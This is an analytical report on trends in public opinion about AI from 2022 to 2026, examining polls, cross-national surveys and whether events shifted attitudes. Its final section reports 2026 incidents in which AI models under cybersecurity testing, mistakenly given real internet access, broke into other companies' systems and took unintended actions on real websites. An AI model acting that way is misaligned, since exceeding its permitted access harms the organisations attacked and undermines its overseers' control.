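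In the United States, views of AI have worsened fastest among young adults. In Britain, ONS found no difference between age groups in the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits, though a higher share of women (42%) than men (34%) did. Almost half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. The share of all adults naming employment as an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. A weakening job market may have worsened views of AI, or AI may have worsened views of the job market, and the series can't show which.

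Other British surveys show a similar level but can't confirm the trend. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 41% of 2,000 people surveyed in April 2026 agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages. The survey is the first wave of a new tracker, so there are no earlier results to compare it with.

The UK government tracks public attitudes to data and AI. According to Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI*, interviewers for the third wave spoke to 4,000 people and another 200 adults with little or no access to digital services. People had become readier to see the benefits of data use but were still anxious about AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), in December 2024. According to Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on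 public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, it drew on more than 5,000 respondents and concluded that concerns dominated public perceptions, with opinion split on whether AI's effects would be good or bad. Both waves predate the rise that ONS later measured. DSIT (2026) began a new survey on science and technology in November 2025, but it has only one year of results.

### How much of the American pattern holds elsewhere?

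American concern about AI jumped in 2023, stayed level, and has risen again since 2025 on questions about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. The jump also appears in the Ipsos international average and, with less precise timing, in nearly every country that Melbourne and KPMG surveyed twice. The plateau was also widespread, although it was an average of countries moving in different directions, and India had no plateau.

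Outside the United States, there is good evidence of the second rise only in Britain. ONS asks about risks and benefits, the same type of question on which American opinion moved. The timing is also similar, as the British figures were flat between 2023 and 2024 and much higher by mid-2026. Ipsos's nervousness question, like Pew's, is about feelings, so a flat Ipsos average in 2026 would not rule out a rise elsewhere on questions about effects. Few other countries have repeated polls on such questions. British polls from September 2026 provide evidence on whether the rise continued.

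### Why richer countries are less hopeful

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a single survey from spring 2025, found that a median of 34% across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% in the United States that year. People in emerging economies (the poorer but fast-growing ones) are more positive about AI than people in advanced economies, and the two groups differ more in hope than in worry. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 82% of people in emerging economies felt optimistic about AI, against 61% in advanced economies, and 74% felt excited, against 51%. The gap in worry was only eight points, 56% against 64%.

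Online samples must explain some of this. Ipsos interviews online adults under 75, who in poorer countries tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI notes that Melbourne and KPMG's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remain after controlling for age and education, so those two factors can't fully explain them. Online sampling could still bias the results, because a young graduate who joins an online panel in Lagos may differ from one who doesn't, and statistical controls can't supply the views of people who are offline.

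The choice of sample matters in rich countries too. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Of these, 93% had used a chatbot and 59% had a degree. The paper cites a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that put chatbot use at 58%. The Prolific respondents tended to expect more benefits than harms from chatbots, while ONS found the opposite balance for AI in general. Some of this difference comes from the question, because people answer more favourably about chatbots than about facial recognition.

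Pollsters have proposed several other explanations:

- **Age of the population.** Ipsos considered whether countries with a younger median age are keener on AI, and found that this was not the main reason.
- **Trust in government.** Ipsos suggested that low trust in the government to regulate AI could account for some American nervousness, since only 31% of Americans have it, the lowest share of 30 countries. Across all 30, though, the correlation between trust in government and nervousness is 0.04, or practically nothing. The correlation between trust in government and excitement is 0.71. Japan, with 32% trust, was the least nervous country. Singapore, with 81%, was more nervous than average.
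- **Expected gains.** Ipsos thought the most compelling reason was that the keenest countries expect AI to improve their economies. This is true as a description but weak as an explanation, since a person who is enthusiastic about AI will probably expect it to help the economy.
- **Greater relative benefit.** Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more to people in places short of doctors, teachers and other services. They did not test this.

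Comparisons of levels of concern between countries are unreliable. Japan is the least nervous country in the Ipsos survey, at 29%, but the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70% of Japanese people were worried. Ipsos asks whether people agree with a statement, while Melbourne and KPMG ask how strongly they feel an emotion and count people who answer "moderately" as worried. Translation may add to the difference.

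### What kind of rules people want

Countries that are enthusiastic about AI can also support regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, who rated on a seven-point scale whether AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States, even though China is among the most enthusiastic countries about AI and the other two are among the least. Support was lowest in India and South Africa, though still well above the midpoint.

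The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages with randomly varied features. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or public safety, put either government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently, the effect of a feature is the difference between how often people pick proposals with it and without it.

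Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation, roughly 56% against 44%. The preferences for government over firms, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as large. People rated even the less popular options above the midpoint, so most respondents would rather have a kind of regulation they like less than no regulation.

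Countries agreed most about safety, and less about who should regulate:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Who should be in charge | National or international rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany | Strong preference for safety | Government | International |
| United States | Strong preference for safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Leans to safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |
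| Brazil | Weaker preference for safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Weaker preference for safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest preference for safety | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American government's approach, which stresses innovation and market-led governance, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. The experiment does not show how much people would give up for safety, because the proposals were hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by choosing one. The samples came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and education.

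People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of the three preferences. If the link with perceived risk is causal, a rise in concern such as Britain's should increase demand for safety rules. Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less than everyone else. Senior officials mostly come from that group, so they may underestimate how cautious the public is.

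## Did ChatGPT and other salient events change people's minds?

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI jumped in the United States and in most other countries with repeated polls. The usual explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, the interviews behind the lower American figure took place two weeks after the release. The launch therefore came before the jump Pew measured, although ChatGPT reached most of its users during it. Several other things happened in the same months.

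| Date | Event or survey |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew: 38% more concerned than excited |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months |
| Early April 2023 | YouGov: 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
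| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew: 52% more concerned than excited |

Two surveys give one number, the difference between them. Let *c*, *g*, *l* and *s* be the effects of ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the letter and the statement, and let *r* be the effect of everything else. Pew's data then tell us only that

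*c* + *g* + *l* + *s* + *r* = 14 points

and countless combinations add up to 14. The letter could account for the whole rise, or concern could have climbed by about two points a month without any of these events mattering. One of them might even have reassured people while the others alarmed them.

Pew also asked how much people had heard about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern rose by 16 points (to 47%) among people who had heard a lot, and by 19 points (to 58%) among those who had heard a little. If following the news closely had changed people's minds, concern should have risen more among those who had heard a lot. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because the share who had heard a lot grew by seven points, so some people changed groups between December and August.

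### The letter and the statement

YouGov polled Americans about the pause soon after the letter came out, and 69% supported it. A few days later, YouGov put the same question to a third of its second April sample, and 61% supported it. That drop is slightly more than chance would explain with a group that small. The letter's effect may already have been wearing off, but the preceding questions were also different, which could have affected the answers.

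Respondents whose question did not mention the letter supported a pause almost as strongly, so most supporters apparently did not need the letter to persuade them. Later polls vary too much to show the letter's effect. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists three YouGov results for a six-month pause, ranging from 56% to 80%.

AI Impacts also reports that most Americans agreed with the extinction statement when pollsters showed it to them. People can agree with a sentence they have never seen before, so this doesn't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. YouGov's extinction question is a better test, since it deals with the same subject. Concern was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, before the statement, so a lasting rise is unlikely. Polls could have missed a brief rise in June.

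### The Swiss surveys before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* reports two surveys of Swiss adults, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of another 1,488 in July and August 2023, at about the time of Pew's second survey. Respondents considered seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each one, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide and chose how much control humans should have.

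Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share giving either that answer or the milder "rather unacceptable" rose from 47% to 52%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most people still wanted some mix of human and AI decision-making, but that share fell from 72% to 67%.

People became warier of kinds of AI that had changed much less than chatbots had. The survey covered uses such as setting insurance premiums and releasing prisoners, which ChatGPT does not do. The researchers also told respondents to think of systems already in use, such as voice assistants and face recognition, and to disregard the killer machines of films. One possible reason they give for the increased wariness is that the public's idea of what AI is had changed.

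The study shows that acceptance fell over the same 17 months in which generative AI boomed. It can't show that the boom was the cause, for several reasons:

- The 17 months contain every other development of the period, including a large increase in Swiss news coverage of AI.
- There are only two waves, so nobody can tell whether acceptance was already falling before 2022.
- Nobody escaped the boom, so there is no comparison group. In the second wave 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT. Only 54 people had not, and a percentage based on 54 people has a margin of error of about 13 points.
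- The study is a repeated cross-section, not a panel.

The change differed by education and gender. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, but men's fell significantly only for loans. Anyone attributing the change to ChatGPT alone would have to explain why it affected these groups so differently.

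### Did news about ChatGPT change views of it?

*People’s awareness and acceptance of ChatGPT in Germany* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2023) compared about 1,000 internet users surveyed in late January 2023 with another 1,000 surveyed on 10–14 March, before GPT-4 or the letter could affect the answers. The share who knew of ChatGPT rose from 28% to 46%. About 55% were impressed by it both times, and worry that it would replace human labour fell by six points. The two surveys used different polling companies, which could account for a change of that size, but there is no sign that hearing about ChatGPT frightened people.

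A Dutch study followed the same people through most of 2023 and measured what their newspapers and news sites were publishing. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, wanted to know whether the press was stirring up a panic about ChatGPT. They collected 2,056 articles from January to October 2023. A language model labelled every sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's on a test set of 100 sentences. Panel members had reported how many days a week they read each outlet, so the researchers could estimate what each person had probably seen in the four weeks before a survey wave:

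exposure = sum over outlets of (days read per week × number of articles × average tone)

They then tested whether this exposure predicted a change in people's answers, allowing for what each person had answered in the previous wave.

News helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54% of those with high news exposure would learn of it by the next wave, against 45% of those with low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how large an impact people expected ChatGPT to have on society, or on whether they expected that impact to be good or bad. Over the year, the panel's views became slightly more positive, and people came to expect a smaller impact. The proportion of negative sentences in the coverage fell.

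The finding has limits. The researchers asked about reading habits only once, and errors in people's answers make a real effect look smaller. They did not analyse coverage of ChatGPT on television or social media. If all outlets covered it in much the same way, readers of different papers would have been influenced equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The panel also shrank from 2,216 people to 1,128, and fewer still passed the quality checks.

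The Dutch panel's view of ChatGPT became slightly more positive during the months when Americans became more worried about AI. Yet the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that Dutch worry about AI in general rose sharply between 2022 and the end of 2024. People can apparently like the chatbot and still grow more uneasy about AI as a whole. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT itself caused the jump in concern, though the wider debate it set off could have.

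Social media posts carry exact dates, but they are an imperfect substitute for polls because they come only from people who choose to post, sometimes with something to sell. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that the tone of tweets about AI changed abruptly after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because of cryptocurrency posts. Other topics showed no abrupt change. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found a smaller share of neutral posts about AI on the Chinese platform Weibo after GPT-4's release.

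### Eleven Americans a day

Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built a survey that could date changes in opinion much more closely. Every day since 18 April 2024, a program has recruited 11 new American adults from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, at a cost of about three dollars a day. They say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones codes from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The question doesn't directly measure concern about AI or support for regulation, though support for development should fall as concern grows.

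By 31 May 2026 the survey had 8,551 respondents. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, reports that average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Americans in the survey still leaned towards support, but by about half as much. (The paper's discussion section describes a fall from +1.5 to +0.5 over 25 months, which contradicts its own results.)

Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. Jones estimated that date by fitting two straight lines joined at the point that best matched the data, with a standard error of 19 days. Support fell faster among younger respondents than older ones, in line with the age pattern in Pew's and Gallup's surveys of Americans.

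The respondents are paid volunteers, and only 5% of them are 65 or older, so the average is a poor estimate of national opinion. The trend is more trustworthy if the kind of person who joins Prolific has not changed much.

### How big a jump could the series detect?

Jones gives 95% intervals of 0.94 to 1.03 for the first month and 0.40 to 0.51 for the last, or about ±0.05. These are too narrow for 330 people. The margin depends on the standard deviation, *s*, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Jones doesn't state it, but we can work it out from the comparison of men and women. Their averages were 1.34 and 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.74 for the gap, or ±0.07. There were 3,829 men and 4,631 women, so

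0.07 ≈ 1.96 × *s* × √(1/3,829 + 1/4,631)

which makes *s* about 1.6. For 330 people the margin should be 1.96 × 1.6/√330, or about ±0.17. A margin of ±0.05 would take nearly 4,000 people.

The error may have come from dividing by the sample size twice. Averages of 11 people have a standard deviation of about 1.6/√11 = 0.48. Dividing that by √30, for 30 daily averages, leads to the correct margin of ±0.17, while dividing it by √330 leads to ±0.05. Jones's main conclusions still hold after the correction, because the fall of 0.53, from 0.99 to 0.46, is larger than the roughly 0.24 that chance would explain. The interval for the long-run trend fits a standard deviation of 1.6, so that calculation seems to be right.

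We can use the same figures to calculate how large a jump must be for us to detect it in the series. If we compare equal numbers of people questioned just before and just after an event, an 80% chance of detecting a jump at the usual 5% significance level requires a jump of at least 2.8 × 1.6 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of people on each side.

| Period on each side of the event | People on each side | Smallest jump the series would probably detect |
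| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 11 | 1.9 |
| 1 week | 77 | 0.72 |
| 30 days | 330 | 0.35 |
| 90 days | 990 | 0.20 |

A jump of 0.35 would require about one person in three to move a full step down the scale, for example from "agree" to "somewhat agree", and very few news stories do that. Comparing the 90 days before an event with the 90 days after it doesn't solve the problem. At the rate of decline since April 2025, support would fall by 0.24 between the two periods without any event, which is more than the jump we would be looking for.

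If opinion follows a bell curve, Pew's 2023 jump from 38% to 52% is a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations, or nearly 0.6 points on Jones's scale. Had the daily survey been running in 2023, it would probably have detected a shift of that size if one event had caused it, but it would have missed four events that each caused a quarter of it.

### Does any event match April 2025?

With a standard error of 19 days, the turning point falls somewhere between about 12 March and 25 May 2025. Jones names no event as the cause. In those ten weeks OpenAI released o3, a new reasoning model, and an image generator that filled social media with cartoon portraits. Either is a possible cause, but almost any ten weeks in recent AI history contain something comparable, so an event's timing would be weak evidence that it caused the change.

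The shape of the change is also evidence against a single event as the cause. If one event had shocked the public, support should have dropped suddenly and then levelled off or recovered. Jones used a method that detects changes in slope and found a rise that turned into a decline lasting more than a year. An event could explain this only if it kept lowering support throughout that time. The method will also pick a date even if opinion turned gradually over several months, in which case the 19 days understate the uncertainty.

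The change appears earlier in other polls. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose by six points between December 2024 and March 2025, while Jones's fitted line was still rising. YouGov also found that the share who felt sceptical about AI rose by eight points over the same winter, though most of that increase had disappeared a year later. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry, however, fell from 48% to 31% between August 2024 and June 2025.

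The turning point in support for AI development was not apparent at the time. *Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) found no reliable trend in the first 214 days of data. In June 2025, a press release titled *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (PR Newswire, 2025) announced that Americans were becoming more supportive, based on a year of data that ended in April 2025, almost exactly at the peak.

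### Which changes were jumps and which were drift?

American concern about AI seems to have jumped in 2023 rather than risen gradually, because Pew's figure hardly moved in the year before the rise and has hardly moved since. Nobody knows how the rise was spread over the months between Pew's surveys. YouGov's question about extinction offers a small clue. Concern on that question was already at its highest in early April 2023, so if it rose that spring, it probably did so before the one-sentence statement appeared. But YouGov first asked the question that April, so concern about extinction may not have risen.

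The decline in public opinion of AI since 2025 looks more like gradual drift than a reaction to one event. Jones's respondents became less supportive over 13 months, and the odds that their written reasons mentioned water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year, from a very low starting point. Complaints about what data centers consume seem more likely to build up gradually than to start with one news story. However, YouGov (2026) found 47% expecting negative effects on society in March 2026, the same as in June 2025, though the answer options differed.

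A series of small jumps would look the same as drift in these data. Ten events that each lowered support by 0.1 would produce roughly the decline that Jones measured, without any of them being detectable in the survey. Such a series would also fit the idea that attention builds through repeated experience of a problem. But the data make it unlikely that one large shock in the spring of 2025 turned Americans against AI.

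Jones's published results stop before the AI incidents of summer 2026. Jones predicted that average support would be 0.01 in December 2026, assuming the recent decline continued. If the incidents caused a large, sudden drop, support should by now be well below that forecast.

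## What did the warnings and incidents of summer and autumn 2026 change?

At the end of July 2026, two months after Jones's published series ended, AI companies began admitting that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In the second week of September, people inside the industry warned in public that AI could kill everyone. Pollsters had surveyed Americans in the months before and did so again within days. The episode is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on AI risk, in which an abrupt change in what people hear, outside researchers' control, lets them compare opinion before and after. It has no comparison group because the news reached the whole country at once.

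### The order of events

The break-ins happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the real internet. CNN reported a similar admission by Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported one by Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

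These disclosures only partly fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. They came suddenly and revealed the possibility of harm, but they did no visible damage to a town or community.

The warnings came within days of one another. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Kanchwala's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution, and argued that decisions about safety should not stay inside companies. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) called this the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry, so Americans could have heard such warnings before September.

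On 9 September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly estimated the risk of extinction. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on how fast companies should develop the most capable models. By 16 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). President Trump dismissed the warnings and continued to present AI as an economic and technological priority. On 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

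| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes the first of its disclosures |
| August | Meta confirms that one of its models entered another company's systems |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Hubinger gives an estimate of extinction risk |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay on pacing the frontier |
| By 16 September | Altman and Musk have called for a slowdown, and Trump has dismissed the fears |
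| 29 September | Trump signs the White House Accord |
| 9 October | Anthropic discloses that its models took unintended actions on real websites |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |

The last disclosure, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came after the interviews for all the polls below that have published results.

### The polls that followed

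Politico published the first American poll on 16 September, based on interviews by the London firm Public First. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist that weekend and published the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

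Three more polls came out over the next month. Quinnipiac University Poll published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the results of a poll that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted for the Associated Press. The last was *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

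| Poll | Interviews | Respondents | Question and main answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity: 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Published tables cover 1,401 registered voters | How serious the risks of AI are: roughly 42% very serious |
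| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a random panel | Pace of AI development: 64% too quick, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival: 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Navigator | Early October | National survey | Regulation of AI: 66% want more, 12% want less |

The 42% is an estimate, the average of YouGov's results for Democrats (53%), independents (45%) and Republicans (29%), assuming the three groups are the same size.

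Public First reported a margin of error of ±2.2 points for Politico's poll, but the true margin is probably closer to three points than two. The reported figure is what a simple random sample of 2,064 people would have. CBS News (2026) gave ±2.7 points for a May poll of the same number of adults, presumably because it allowed for weighting, and NORC gave ±2.9 for a slightly larger sample.

### Why the most quoted figures can't show a change

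The Politico figure of 63% spread most widely. Common Dreams used it in the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune rounded it up to "about two-thirds". The figure includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, and the 26% who chose "moderate" may not be afraid at all. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain.

It is unclear how much of this was new in September. In the nearest earlier poll, which Jain reported from late May and early June, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Comparing that with the 63% doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because Jain's pollsters asked whether extinction was likely and Public First asked how great the risk was. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully answer "not likely" to the first question and "significant"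 to the second. The 27% and the 37% differ by ten points, but nobody can say how much of that gap comes from the wording and how much from sampling registered voters in one poll and all adults in the other.

Quinnipiac's 73% has the same problem. Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure of its own, and the closest comparison is YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race, on which 43% of Americans were concerned in June 2025. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to be concerned about.

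Comparing different pollsters can also make opinion appear to move the wrong way. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans in a May Economist/YouGov poll said AI development was too fast. In late September, NORC found 64%. The drop more likely reflects differences between the polls than a more relaxed public, since the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown during the same period. YouGov's online volunteers and NORC's random panel may give different answers, or NORC's option "about the right pace" may have drawn more people than YouGov's alternatives did.

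Results on a pause varied just as much within September. Politico offered two choices, and 48% said AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS's respondents also preferred slowing to stopping. Many people choose a middle option when there is one and a pause when there isn't. Even Politico's 48% is lower than the 57% to 61% that YouGov measured in April 2023 and close to Rethink Priorities' 51% from the same month, so these polls give no reason to think the warnings made a pause more popular than it was in 2023.

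Comparable figures are scarce partly because pollsters write new questions after a dramatic event, and there are no earlier answers to compare. On 10 September, the day after Hubinger's estimate, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)). The answers could describe British opinion that day, but without an earlier reading they could not show whether Hubinger, Coxon or anyone else had changed it.

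### What the repeated questions show

Three of the American questions have an earlier reading from the same pollster within a year.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 |
| Navigator: want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (early October) | +6 |
| Navigator: AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August) | 16% (September), 21% (early October) | +10 since August |

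Quinnipiac itself called its result little changed. The share expecting more good than harm was 34%, about the same as in March, and 13% had no opinion. How large a change might this poll have missed? If Quinnipiac interviewed about 1,500 people each time and weighting raised the variance by half, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(1.5 × 2 × 0.25/1,500) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. The true change therefore probably lies between a fall of about six points and a rise of about two. A jump like Pew Research Center's 14 points in 2023 is out of the question.

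The warnings may still have affected people. Quinnipiac asked about "day-to-day lives", and an AI model that breaks into a company's network, or might one day kill everyone, has little to do with whether AI helps someone write emails this week. Quinnipiac's figures show that people separate the two. At least 20% of respondents must have been concerned about human survival without expecting more harm than good in daily life, since 73% held the first view and only 53% held the second. So the poll is good evidence that Americans' opinion of AI in everyday use did not worsen further between March and September, but poor evidence about their fear of catastrophe.

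For catastrophe, the best repeated question is YouGov's on the end of the human race. The September results that YouGov published by ideology, with 61% of liberals concerned (up from 42% in 2023) and 44% of conservatives, allow a rough estimate of the national figure. If about a quarter of Americans are liberals, and no other group was less concerned than conservatives, then at least

0.25 × 61 + 0.75 × 44 ≈ 48%

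of all Americans were concerned. That would be five points above June 2025 and slightly above the series' earlier high of 46%. Concern about extinction had probably risen, then. But 15 months separate June 2025 from September 2026, and YouGov's other questions were already turning negative in the first half of 2025. The rise could have been complete before the first model broke into anything.

The same objection applies to Navigator's six-point rise in support for regulation. With samples of about 1,000 and the same allowance for weighting, chance could produce a difference of about five points, so the rise is probably real. But Navigator's earlier figure dates from December, almost eight months before the first disclosure. A steady increase of 0.6 points a month would have brought support to 66% in October without any incidents or warnings. Support did rise in a year when it was already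 high, and frequent AI users also favoured more regulation.

The poll question about issue priorities was asked at the most useful times for measuring a change. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose by four points between December and August, to 11%, and then by ten points to 21% in early October. At the earlier rate it would have reached about 12%. With samples of about 1,000, chance could account for a difference of about four points between August and October. Navigator says AI grew more than any other issue it tested during the year, although it was still far behind inflation, which was at 61%.

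The salience of AI clearly rose around the time of the events. Support for regulation rose over a longer period that includes them, and concern rose or stayed level depending on which concern the pollster asked about. This pattern is what we would expect if the events mostly made people who already disliked AI think about it more, rather than persuading people who liked it. But Navigator polls different people each time, so we can't tell whether those who now give AI priority were already worried about it in December.

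### Was opinion already moving?

The evidence from the United States is mixed. Neither the June figure from Pew Research Center (2026) nor the June–July wave in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) differed significantly from that pollster's previous reading, which suggests that opinion was fairly stable at the start of the period. Pew has asked its question only about once a year, so it has no autumn reading.

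Worry about AI's effect on jobs was already rising. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs had risen from 62% to 75% in a year. So a September poll showing more worry about jobs than a 2025 poll would not be evidence that the warnings caused the increase.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings, and its title describes a continuing rise. An increase in September could reflect the warnings, but it fits at least as well with a continuation of the 13-point rise that the ONS had already measured by June, before any of the events in the chronology.

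### Incidents, warnings and an election at once

Suppose the ten-point rise in AI's priority since August did come from something that happened in those weeks. There are several candidates.

The incidents came six weeks before the warnings, which helps somewhat in separating their effects. By August, Anthropic and Meta had both made disclosures, and Navigator's reading that month was only four points above December's. This suggests that the early break-ins did not, on their own, make AI a priority for many people. But Navigator gives only the month of its interviews, so they may have preceded most of the coverage. Disclosures also continued into September. The Express Tribune reported on 16 September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. People who read about the warnings that week probably read about incidents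 too.

The effects of the individual warnings on public opinion can't be separated. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were four days apart. Even Jones's daily survey recruits only 44 people in that time, too few to detect a jump smaller than about 0.95 points. A jump of that size would be nearly twice the total fall in support over the two years to May 2026.

In a Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders were sincere when they said the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the statements were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans must therefore distrust these leaders but still believe their warnings, which is not unreasonable, since calling a product deadly is an unusual way to seek profit. These answers can't show that the statements changed minds,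 because people who already feared AI would be more likely to find the warnings sincere.

Politicians were also talking about AI during the midterm campaign. Trump dismissed the fears, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and testing. Greater attention to politics in general can't by itself explain the Navigator result, because respondents must choose five issues and not every issue can rise at once. Campaign speeches and advertisements about AI could explain it. The polls probably had some effect themselves, since Politico's figure was in the headlines by 16 September, before YouGov, NORC and Navigator started interviewing.

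AI's priority rose about nine points beyond its earlier trend. As with the jump of 2023, the polls can't show how much of the rise came from the incidents, the researchers' warnings, the company leaders' statements or the campaign. To separate them, pollsters would need to have asked in September which of these stories people had heard, then compared the changes among people who had heard different ones. Even that comparison would be weak, because people who follow one AI story tend to follow the others. A randomised experiment that showed some people Coxon's post and others a report of a break-in could at least reveal which is more persuasive.

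### Did the change last?

Navigator's priority figure was still rising in early October, about four weeks after Coxon resigned, and was five points higher than in September. A brief scare would have begun to fade by then if nothing had renewed it, but Trump had signed the Accord a few days earlier, which kept AI in the news. Four weeks is too short to tell a lasting change from the early alarm in Downs's cycle.

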